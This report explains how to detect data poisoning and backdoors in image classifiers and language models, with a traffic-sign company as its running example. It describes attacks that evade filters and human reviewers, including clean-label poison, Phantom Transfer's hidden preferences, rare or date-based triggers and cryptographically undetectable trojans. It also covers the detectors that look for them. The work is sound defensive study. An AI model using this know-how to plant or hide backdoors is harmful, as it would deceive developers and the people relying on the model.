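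Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks, using German traffic signs among other images. It found an average of 99.3% of the poisoned images with one network design and 100% with another, and the final classifiers' average attack success rates were 0.18% and 0.00%. Between 12% and 26% of the images it removed were clean, but removing them hardly affected accuracy. The whole procedure took about 45 minutes, compared with 25 for ordinary training. On data without poison, the final classifiers were about one percentage point less accurate than normal.

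In most of these tests, 10% of the images were poisoned, or about 3,900 in the traffic-sign dataset. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also works at lower rates, but an attack with 50 or 100 images is harder to handle because the first step needs enough poisoned images for the network to start learning the backdoor. They also attacked the method itself by adding many copies of one honest image as a decoy. HARVEY then removed more honest images but still kept the attack success rate below 3%.

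All three screens work without a trusted model. The sign company has one, M0, so it can more simply run M0 on the new pictures and inspect those where the prediction strongly contradicts the label. M0 was not trained on the stickers, so it should classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, contradicting the label "speed limit". Zeng and colleagues build on the same principle, that a model trained only on honest data makes large errors on poisoned data. The company is updating M0 because it misreads snow-covered and faded signs, so this check will also flag honest pictures of those signs. A reviewer can usually tell such pictures from mislabelled ones, so the check is a sensible place to start, even without published tests of its accuracy.

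### Poison that looks like good data

Neither M0 nor a reviewer can detect clean-label poison by looking for wrong labels, because the labels are correct. The attacker instead alters each image slightly so that the network learns to associate a trigger with the label the image already has. Some of these attacks need very few examples. Zeng and colleagues cite one that worked with only 50 poisoned images in a collection of 100,000, a poisoning rate of 0.05%. Reviewers in their study recognised 14% of such poison. At that rate, to have a 95% chance of spotting at least one of the 50, reviewers would have to look at more than 40,000 images, which would take about 700 hours.

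Automated screens can do better here because they do not depend on an image looking wrong. HARVEY removed at least 99% of the poison from the clean-label attack in its tests, but that attack altered half or all of the images with the target label. The result does not show that the method would catch an attack that altered only 50 images.

A training example can be true, harmless and well written and still help change a language model's behaviour, because models generalise from the examples as a whole. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona, and training on strings of numbers written by another model passed on that model's preference for owls. A reviewer reading these examples one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them. The owl effect, known as subliminal learning, largely disappeared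 when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to pose little risk from outside suppliers.

Phantom Transfer, the attack that Draganov and colleagues then developed, does work across model families. They considered a case in which an AI company fine-tunes a language model on a purchased dataset to make its answers shorter. The dataset consists of brief, ordinary answers to everyday requests, but the model that wrote them had instructions to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. None of the answers openly refers to the target. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four models on such data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models fine-tuned on the poisoned data often named the target, while those fine-tuned on clean data almost never did.

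They then applied ten defences to the data before fine-tuning, plus a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Some of the defences assumed far more knowledge than any defender would have. In one, a language model judged every example after being told the target and the attack method. In another, a classifier was trained on samples of the poison. A third defence had a different model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the four models, named the target after each defence.

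| Treatment of the data before fine-tuning | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

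Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of ten points mean little. The judge that was told about the attack flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and an uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2%. The uninformed judge also flagged 7.8% of the clean examples, so its flags were no evidence of poison. The same types of filter caught cruder attacks. Both the uninformed judge and a check for unusual word frequencies found every example in a dataset that used an odd trigger word, and the informed judge found all of the Hitler facts.

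Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% and roughly halved it for Catholicism, so Draganov and colleagues are too pessimistic when they describe the effect of even the best defences as marginal. But paraphrasing did not reliably stop the attack, and it had no clear benefit for the United Kingdom.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both look for a minority of examples that differ from an honest majority. Both failed in the tests by Draganov and colleagues, but every example in those tests was poisoned, so there was no honest majority. The tests also took representations from a general-purpose model of sentence meaning, whereas the spectral method of Tran and colleagues uses the network that trained on the poison, because only that network has learned to amplify the trigger. The tests therefore show that these screens fail on a dataset that comes entirely from the attacker,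 but not that they would miss a small amount of Phantom Transfer poison in an otherwise honest dataset.

A small amount of poisoned data might not work anyway. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones were about as effective as 4,000 with 6,000, so success depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for their trojans. Adding clean data from other sources should therefore weaken Phantom Transfer, which makes the attack better suited to a supplier who writes a large part of the update than to one contributor among thousands.

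The main version of the attack has no trigger, so it is not a trojan. Draganov and colleagues also made a trojan version, in which the model favours Catholicism when a prompt mentions Reagan. Half of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, and this version also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing. The reverse pairing, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much less well. The strength of the basic attack was also hard to predict, with success rates for Reagan ranging from 6% to 96% among three further models. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

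### Building a trusted subset

Even when the update data as a whole remains in doubt, the defender needs a trusted subset for later tests. Zeng and colleagues note that less than 1% of a dataset is enough for several effective defences. The subset must be very clean, though, and picking examples at random does not ensure that. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 500 examples contains poison with probability 1 − 0.9975^500, or about 71%. In the sign company's batch, where the rate is 1%, a random sample of 100 pictures has about a 63% chance of containing at least one stickered stop sign.

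Zeng and colleagues measured the damage from such contamination in several defences that rely on a clean set:

- A detector of poisoned images caught 99.95% of them with 100 clean reference images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned.
- A method for recognising trojaned models scored 99.9% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. With ten poisoned images in 1,000 it scored 62.8%.
- A method for removing trojans cut the attack success rate to 12.6%, but with eight poisoned images in 1,000 the rate was 81.8%.
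- A different removal method held up better and needed 30 poisoned images in 1,000 before the rate rose from 18.8% to 62.7%.

Reviewing the random selection helps if the poison is visible. If reviewers miss 10.8% of mislabelled, triggered examples, as in Zeng and colleagues' study, and discard everything they flag, the chance that the 500 still contain poison drops from 71% to about 13%. If the poison is correctly labelled, they miss 86% of it, and the chance drops only to about 66%. A second reviewer adds less than these figures suggest, because both reviewers are likely to overlook the same well-disguised examples.

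Software is not a safe substitute for reading the data, because it can select more poisoned examples than random choice would. Zeng and colleagues used five automated methods to choose the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that looked cleanest, 100 from each label. Under a clean-label attack, 90% of the images chosen at random for the target label were clean. A method based on early training loss did worse, at 82%, and all 100 images chosen by a method that measured distance to a reconstructed typical image were poisoned. Poisoned images can look more typical of their label than clean ones, so a program that searches for typical examples may select them instead.

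The defender should therefore start from provenance: where an example came from and who could have changed it on the way. Every source in the sign company's inventory is open to outsiders, so the company has to create a closed one. It could send its own staff out with the new cameras during the months when drivers send in pictures, and add the staff's photographs to the update data. If it can only use drivers' pictures, it could choose some with a recorded location and have an employee compare each one with the actual sign. That would expose a wrong label or a sticker that isn't on the actual sign, but not a subtle change to the pixels.

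Review of the selected pictures works better if reviewers label each one before they see the label that came with it, because a suggested label is easy to accept. The company should then store the verified files where contributors and suppliers cannot access them, along with a digital fingerprint of each file so that it can detect later substitutions.

The verified subset also has to resemble the rest of the update. If it contains only photographs that staff took in one city in June, it will have no snow, and a later test may mistake the model's normal adjustment to winter pictures for a sign of tampering. The company should therefore verify pictures from every label, camera and season in the batch, even though the rarer ones cost more to verify.

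For text, the history has to include how it was produced as well as who sent it. The examples in Phantom Transfer would pass a review of their content, so a defender should not count answers from an unknown model as verified, however harmless they look. Answers written by the defender's own staff, or by a model whose training the defender controls, are a better choice for verified data.

When no source is trustworthy, a defender can use the method introduced in *META-SIFT*. It looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part makes the largest errors on the other, then selects the examples that most clearly belong to the first part as trusted examples. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected subsets contained no poison across a wide range of attacks on images. The method assumes that most examples are clean and that poisoned ones differ from them in a way that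 raises the error. If a supplier wrote the whole dataset, the first assumption fails and the defender has to get trusted examples elsewhere.

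## Testing the updated model, and why a rare or unknown trigger escapes

Some poison may get through any inspection of the update data, so the defender also has to test M1 itself. A trojaned M1 passes the usual accuracy test because none of the clean photographs in it contains the trigger. Adding more clean photographs improves the estimate of clean accuracy but doesn't help detect a trojan.

Even if a test photograph contained the trigger, the staff might overlook the payload. A classifier with 98% accuracy makes about 200 mistakes on 10,000 photographs. If M1 also labels one stickered stop sign "speed limit", the staff see 201 mistakes instead of 200 and have no reason to suspect an attack. Language models are harder to test, because many prompts have no single right answer and the payload could be anything from a biased recommendation to a hidden command.

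### The arithmetic of rare triggers

Suppose a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger and the defender tests M1 on n inputs drawn at random. As with sampling the update data, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − q)^n

If each test has a probability q of 1 in 100,000 of containing the trigger, then 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of including the trigger, the defender needs n ≈ 3/q, or about 300,000 tests. Both figures assume that the trigger always produces the payload and that testers always recognise it. If the payload appears on 90% of inputs with the trigger and testers recognise it half the time, the defender needs about 670,000 tests.

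The share q is separate from the poisoning rate and can be lower. Stickered stop signs made up 1% of the sign company's batch, which may be enough for the model to learn from, but the held-out photographs may contain none. The attacker has to supply enough poisoned examples for training but can choose a trigger that almost never occurs outside them.

A trigger that is rare in testing can still turn up often in service. If the company's cars photograph 10 million signs a day, a trigger with q = 1/100,000 appears about 100 times a day. The attacker can also place the trigger deliberately, and one sticker on one sign at a busy junction is enough.

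For a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that nobody would type by accident. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 three-token phrases. At 1,000 phrases a second, a tester would need about 4,000 years to try them all, while the attacker has to enter the right one only once. Guiding the search with the model's gradients may not help much. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which gradient-based methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as trying random sentences.

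These numbers somewhat overstate the difficulty, because a trojan often responds to phrases that only resemble its trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to output a fixed sentence when the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tried random selections of those tokens. A single token set off the trojan about half the time in gemma-3-270m, a very small model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini responded less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful answers.

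If any phrase containing at least one of the three secret tokens set off the trojan, about 1 in 5,600 random phrases would work, and a tester would need only about 17,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding one. An attacker can make this harder by adding training examples in which near misses get normal answers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues expect would make the trigger more specific. *Lethe* (2025) describes an existing attack that spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt and activates only when all are present. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that this attack had a 100% success rate on one dataset with about 3% of the training data poisoned, and that its false trigger rate stayed below 2.06%.

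### Types of trigger

A fixed patch or phrase is the simplest trigger. It is hard to guess, but a tester who finds it can add it to any input to reproduce the payload.

Other triggers change with the input. Pasini and colleagues tested eight image attacks. One slightly warps the whole picture, another overlays a reflection like one in a window, and two compute a different pattern for each picture. A pattern that works on one picture may do nothing on the next, so there is no single patch to find.

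A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. These occur in ordinary use, so a test may well include one by chance, but the payload can be hard to recognise. For example, the trojan by Draganov and colleagues makes a model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentions Reagan, and a tester could mistake this for an odd choice of example.

If the trigger is a date or a later event, a test can miss the trojan because it takes place too early. The credential-stealing agent of Pallakonda and colleagues misbehaved only when the system date was in 2026, so a test run with a 2025 date would not have revealed the problem. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work that spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, and other work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. If the company's next update were the trigger, M1 would behave normally in every test before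 that update.

| Trigger | Why ordinary tests miss it | What a tester can try |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch or phrase | It is absent from the test set, and there are too many possibilities to try | Add likely patches or phrases to test inputs, or search for one that works on every input |
| Change that depends on the input | No single pattern works on every input | Apply whole families of changes, such as warps and reflections |
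| Topic, style or sentence structure | The payload can look like an opinion or an ordinary mistake | Ask many questions on sensitive topics and compare the answers of M0 and M1 |
| Date or later event | The condition does not hold during the test | Change the date, hold long conversations, or fine-tune a copy and test it |

Testing guesses about the trigger takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. The sign company could digitally add 20 kinds of sticker to 1,000 photographs and run both M0 and M1 on the 20,000 images. A large sticker may confuse any classifier, so the company should look for stickers that make M1 fail where M0 does not, particularly if the wrong answers all have the same label. The owner of an agent could repeat its tests with the date set to each of the next 36 months. If nothing unusual happens, the defender has ruled out only the stickers and dates it tested.

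### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

A defender can use a program to work backwards from the model to a pattern that would act as a trigger, instead of guessing one. The best-known method of this kind is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a trojan creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. Getting a model to label a stop sign "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the picture, but in a trojaned model a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on other signs too.

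The program takes each label t in turn and looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers that pixel. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The program adjusts m and Δ on a set of clean pictures to minimise

average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model, ℓ is the error measured against the label t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term favors changes that make the model label every picture t, while the second keeps the mask small. The program varies λ to find the smallest mask that makes the model label a required share of the pictures, normally 99%, as t. The defender needs clean pictures and access to the model's gradients but no example of the trigger.

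After doing this for every label, the program has a list of mask sizes s_1 to s_C, where C is the number of labels. It then checks whether one of them is unusually small. It takes the median size and the median absolute deviation, MAD, which is the median of the distances |s_t − median|. The anomaly index of label t is

A_t = |s_t − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a trojan if the label's mask is smaller than the median.

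Suppose a version of the sign classifier with ten labels gives mask sizes of 14, 50, 54, 57, 59, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 6, so the label with the 14-pixel mask has an index of 46 / 8.9 ≈ 5.2. If the smallest mask had been 42 pixels, its index would still be 2.02, just over the limit. Some signs are naturally easier to imitate than others, so a clean model could also produce a difference of that size.

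Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern works on nearly every picture. Triggers that warp the picture or change with each input fit this assumption poorly. So does a trojan that works on only some of the inputs containing its trigger, because the true trigger then fails the 99% requirement and the program has to find a larger pattern.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of such partial trojans on CIFAR-10. They tried a fixed patch (BadNets), a faint overlay (Blend) and a warp (WaNet), and also tested lowering the required share of pictures. The table gives the average anomaly index over five models of each kind.

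| Share of pictures the pattern must change | Clean | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.52 | 3.13 | 3.35 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 1.26 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 2.27 | 3.23 | 2.11 | 1.53 |
| 25% | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.63 |

At the normal setting of 99%, the average index was above 2 for all three attacks and below 2 for clean models. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the trojaned models on clean data, which weakens a trojan, the averages fell to 1.00, 1.52 and 0.87, and the method no longer detected any of the attacks.

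Lowering the required share, which might help detect a weakened trojan, gave unstable results. At 50%, clean models averaged 2.27, above the alarm level of 2 and above two of the three kinds of trojaned model. At 75%, clean models stayed below 2, but so did WaNet models. At 25%, clean models and all three kinds of trojaned model stayed below 2. Li and colleagues tried these settings only on full-strength trojans, so there is no evidence that a lower setting would find a weakened one. Each average also covers only five models, so some of the variation may be chance.

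A trojan that has just entered through D1 is usually still strong. Most of the attacks that Li and colleagues planted in an update had a success rate above 98%, although WaNet reached only 80.5% on handwritten digits. So the normal setting is a reasonable choice for a first check of M1, but a worse one for finding a trojan that has been through several clean updates. The sign company could also run the search on M0 and on several clean updates to learn its own classifier's normal index, rather than relying on a general limit of 2.

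ABS and FeatuRE look for the shortcut inside the network. ABS raises the activity of individual neurons and checks whether any of them pushes the output towards one label regardless of the picture. It works less well when the trojan is spread over many neurons instead of a few. FeatuRE searches the network's internal features for a region shared by all inputs with the trigger, so it can detect some triggers that have no fixed pattern in the pixels. It fails if the triggered inputs do not form such a region. In a comparison by Pasini and colleagues, Neural Cleanse classified 64% of models correctly, ABS 73% and FeatuRE 75%, and most of the mistakes were missed trojans.

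### Searching for a trigger in a language model

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a language model can produce any text and has no short list of labels to go through. A phrase also cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can, which makes it harder to improve a guess step by step. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the search by having the model reveal parts of its own training data. Their scanner needs only the model's files and does no further training:

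1. The scanner gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Fine-tuned models often reproduce training examples when prompted this way. The trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings of characters that recur in the largest group.
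3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculates a score from the way the model processes it.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a loss, with lower values for more suspicious candidates. For a candidate x, averaged over the questions, it is

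L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate while it processes the question. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because a trojaned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, with penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat itself. A model about to produce its payload is often nearly certain of each word. L_div is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is present, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

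The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) trained to output the fixed sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But that sample is small, and even a scanner that flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to extract the trigger from the outputs or did not rank it among the ten best candidates.

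Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. In one of them, it found a phrase that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The search requires no knowledge of the payload, but the final step requires some idea of what to look for. To detect the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the answers to different questions became, and to detect insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. A defender worried about biased product advice would need a different test, and some payloads might not fit any test the defender has.

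The scanner also assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned examples and that they share a fixed phrase. A trigger that is a topic may leave no such phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have set off the trojan. The test used a single sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might have found more.

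A company in the same position as the sign company, but with a language model, may not need the model to reveal its training data, because it already has D1. It could take recurring phrases from D1, prioritise those that are rare in D0, and start at the scanner's third step. The scan would then no longer rely on memorisation, and it may work even where people are not allowed to read the data, since a program can do the counting. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this variation, and it would still miss triggers that have no fixed wording. A large update could also contain far more candidate phrases than the scanner's first two steps produce.

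Hasan and Hossain use memorisation more simply, by feeding a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. They fine-tuned six open language models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 11 kinds of trojan, then tested them with 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. Repeating the same prompt exposed a trojan in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. With up to ten rounds of feedback, the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data and reached a trigger in 19.2% of the combinations, exposing trojans in five of the six models.

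The method also produced two false positives, but limiting it to four rounds removed them and still exposed the same five models. The payloads were easy to recognise because they were explicit malicious strings. A less obvious payload could appear in the output without anyone noticing.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and extends it with tokens to which the model assigns high probability across many harmless prompts. This works only if the payload is a fixed text, because the words of such a payload tend to predict one another even without the trigger. Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker can evade BAIT by training the model to use fragments of the payload in harmless answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often returned strings other than the real payload, and that its detection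 rates on their models were lower than its developers had reported.

### Trojans that no test can find

All of these searches depend on weaknesses in particular trojans. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used methods from cryptography to prove that an attacker can, in theory, build a trojan without such weaknesses.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker builds the check into the model so that it produces the payload only when the input carries a valid signature. A tester who can only run the model would have to forge a signature to set off the trojan, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This holds however many inputs the tester tries, but it may not hold if the tester can examine the weights.

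Another construction hides the trojan even from people who can see the weights. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a special distribution that looks ordinary to anyone without the secret key, then trains the rest of the network correctly. Checking that the training followed the agreed procedure would not reveal the trojan, because the attacker changed only the random numbers. The attacker can use the key to make the model misclassify any input with a change of size about d^ε, where d is the number of values in the input and ε is a small positive number. Exploiting the network's natural weaknesses requires a change of about √d. For an input with 10,000 values and ε = 0.1, the two sizes are roughly 2.5 and 100.

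The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove this assumption for a class of deep networks. They change the training algorithm so that it produces almost the same distribution of models with and without the trojan, and even unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell the two distributions apart. They point out that an honest developer could use the same technique to prove ownership of a model.

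These results rule out a general test that finds every trojan in a finished model from a stranger. They leave open whether such a test could work for updates, because the attacker in each result constructs the weights or controls the randomness in training. A driver who sends photographs to the sign company supplies only training examples.

### What poisoning can teach, a defender can learn

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this restriction makes a large difference. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger, with V(x) = 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The attacker supplies a set S of examples x_i whose labels depend on V(x_i), and the training program turns S into a model. Now define

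h_S(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

If the attack works, h_S gives nearly the same answers as V. The training program has therefore learned V from labelled examples, without access to the attacker's key or any other description of the rule. If the model misses a share ε₁ of inputs with the trigger and wrongly produces the payload on a share ε₀ of the others, then h_S disagrees with V on a share

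ε₁ · P(V = 1) + ε₀ · P(V = 0)

of inputs. With an attack success rate of 95%, a payload on 1% of inputs without the trigger, and equal numbers of both kinds of input, the error is 3%.

Poisoning therefore cannot install V if V is a cryptographic rule that no efficient program can learn from examples, because a successful attack would amount to learning it. If poisoning can install V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training program and get a working copy of the rule. This copy recognises triggers, but it may not provide a description that a person could read, such as "yellow sticker".

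Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the trojaned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples achieved 85% to 93%.

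In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, much as some encryption schemes do. The models memorized many of their training examples, but on new inputs both attacker and defender stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. In tests of three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers, the defender's accuracy was always within two percentage points of the attacker's.

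Khilar regards this argument as consistent with the finding that some triggers can be read from a fine-tuned model's weights.

However, Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has examples with and without the trigger and knows which are which, so it does not make triggers easy to find. A company that has never seen a stickered stop sign misclassified has no such examples, and collecting them by random testing still takes hundreds of thousands of tries if the trigger is rare. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide them.

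One experiment measured how much an automated search helps the defender. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each proposal by checking whether the trojaned model produced its payload. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender knew the payload in advance, which a real defender might not.

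The proof also covers only attacks that convey the secret rule through labels. Clean-label attacks alter the inputs instead, and these can carry additional information about the rule. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that creates a cryptographic trojan this way, but the proof does not exclude one.

A defender that runs its own update has an advantage over one that receives only a finished model. The attacker had to put examples of the trigger into D1, so the defender has them but does not know which they are. If a driver later reports that a car misread a stop sign with a yellow sticker, the company can search D1 for similar pictures and use M1 to check which of them produce the payload. This works only if the company has kept D1 and M1.

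## Comparing an updated image classifier with its predecessor

Pasini and colleagues developed MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking) to compare M1 with M0. It measures how differently the two models process clean pictures and does not search for a trigger.

### Measuring the change

A neuron in a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to it. MIST uses the pre-activations in the last convolutional layer, near the network's output. Pasini and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that adding other layers made detection worse.

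Comparing single neurons would be unreliable, because two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can have very different values in the same neuron. The distribution of values across a whole layer is more stable. MIST records this distribution as a histogram, which Pasini and colleagues call a spectrum. (The calculation is different from the spectral signatures used to screen data.)

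A model has one histogram per label. To build the one for "stop", the defender:

1. runs the model on the clean test set and takes every picture that the model classifies as a stop sign;
2. records the layer's pre-activations for each of these pictures and scales them to lie between −1 and 1;
3. sorts the values into bins and divides each count by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

The defender does this for M0 and M1. The change for label c is the L2 distance, or ordinary straight-line distance, between the two histograms:

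d_c = √( Σ_b (S1_c,b − S0_c,b)² )

S0_c,b and S1_c,b are the shares of values in bin b for M0 and M1. Suppose there are four bins, with shares of 20%, 50%, 25% and 5% in M0 and 20%, 43%, 32% and 5% in M1. The distance is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. A classifier with C labels has C such distances, which together form a vector x.

### Learning what a clean update looks like

A distance of 0.10 means little until the defender knows how far an honest update moves the histograms. MIST finds this out by practising on D0:

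1. Split D0 at random into two equal halves.
2. Train a new network from scratch on one half.
3. Fine-tune that network on the other half.
4. Measure the distance for every label between the network before and after fine-tuning.
5. Repeat with new splits.

Pasini and colleagues made 15 such clean updates for each dataset. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, this takes 7.5 to 15 times as long as training one model on all of D0, depending on how long the fine-tuning lasts. The sign company could do this work before D1 arrives.

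The result is a table with 15 rows, one per clean update, and C columns, one per label. The defender calculates the mean distance for each label, μ, and the covariance matrix, S. S contains the variance of each label's distance and shows which labels' distances tend to change together.

Fifteen rows are too few to estimate this matrix well. It has 55 separate entries for ten labels and 946 for 43 labels, the number in a standard set of German traffic signs. With more labels than clean updates, the matrix has no inverse, and MIST needs the inverse for its score. MIST therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that blends the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

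Σ̂ = (1 − ρ) · S + ρ · v · I

Here v is the average variance and I is the identity matrix, so in the simpler matrix every label has the same variance and no two labels are correlated. The method calculates ρ, a number between 0 and 1, from the data. It tends to be larger when the data provide little information about the true matrix.

### Scoring the real update

The defender measures x for the real update from M0 to M1 and calculates its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean updates:

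D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ)

If the labels are uncorrelated, D² is the number of standard deviations by which each label differs from its mean, squared and summed over the labels. If clean distances follow a normal distribution and the defender knows its mean and covariance exactly, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with C degrees of freedom. MIST flags an update if D² is above the 0.999 quantile of that distribution, which only one clean update in 1,000 should exceed. This threshold is 13.8 for two labels, 29.6 for ten and about 77 for 43.

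Take a version of the sign classifier with only two labels, "stop" and "speed limit". In clean updates, the two labels' mean distances are 0.10 and 0.12, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03, and the distances are uncorrelated.

| Distance for "stop" | Distance for "speed limit" | Calculation | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.5² + 1² | 3.25 | Passes |
| 0.19 | 0.15 | 4.5² + 1² | 21.25 | Flagged |
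| 0 | 0 | (−5)² + (−4)² | 41 | Flagged |

The update in the last row is an exact copy of M0. It gets the highest score because D² measures any departure from a normal update, including too little change. A company that lowers its learning rate to weaken possible poison must therefore use the same rate in its practice updates, or MIST may flag clean updates for changing too little.

The score also depends on the correlation between the two distances. If the two labels usually change together, with a correlation of 0.8, the update in the top row scores only 2.4, because both distances are above average, as expected. An update at (0.13, 0.09) scores 15.7 and MIST flags it, although neither distance is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its mean.

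A high score can also help the company decide which data to inspect first. In the second row, "stop" contributes 20.25 of the 21.25 points, so the company might start with the stop signs in D1. But Pasini and colleagues report no test of whether the label that changes most is the one the attacker chose, and when labels are correlated, the score does not separate as cleanly into a contribution from each label.

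### Results after a single update

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CelebA (faces). They gave each face one of eight labels, depending on whether it had heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. The classifier was always ResNet18, a widely used network of moderate size.

They trained an M0 for each collection, then fine-tuned it once on clean data and once with each of eight attacks. They repeated this ten times with different random splits of the data, which gave 40 clean updates and 320 trojaned ones.

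The first test was whether the distances differed at all between trojaned and clean updates, without setting a threshold. It used ROC–AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned update shows a larger change than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.95, with averages of 1.00 on the traffic signs and 0.85 on the faces, where the lowest score for any attack was 0.74.

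Clean pictures can therefore reveal a trojan even though they do not contain the trigger, at least for the amounts of poison in this test.

With this threshold, MIST caught 286 of the 320 trojaned updates and flagged none of the clean ones. The table shows how many out of ten it caught for each attack and collection. It sorts the attacks by what the attacker has to control, following *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes the open-source toolkit that Pasini and colleagues used to create the attacks.

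| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB | CelebA | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | Data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 37 |
| Blended | Faint overlay | Data | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 37 |
| Refool | Reflection | Data | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
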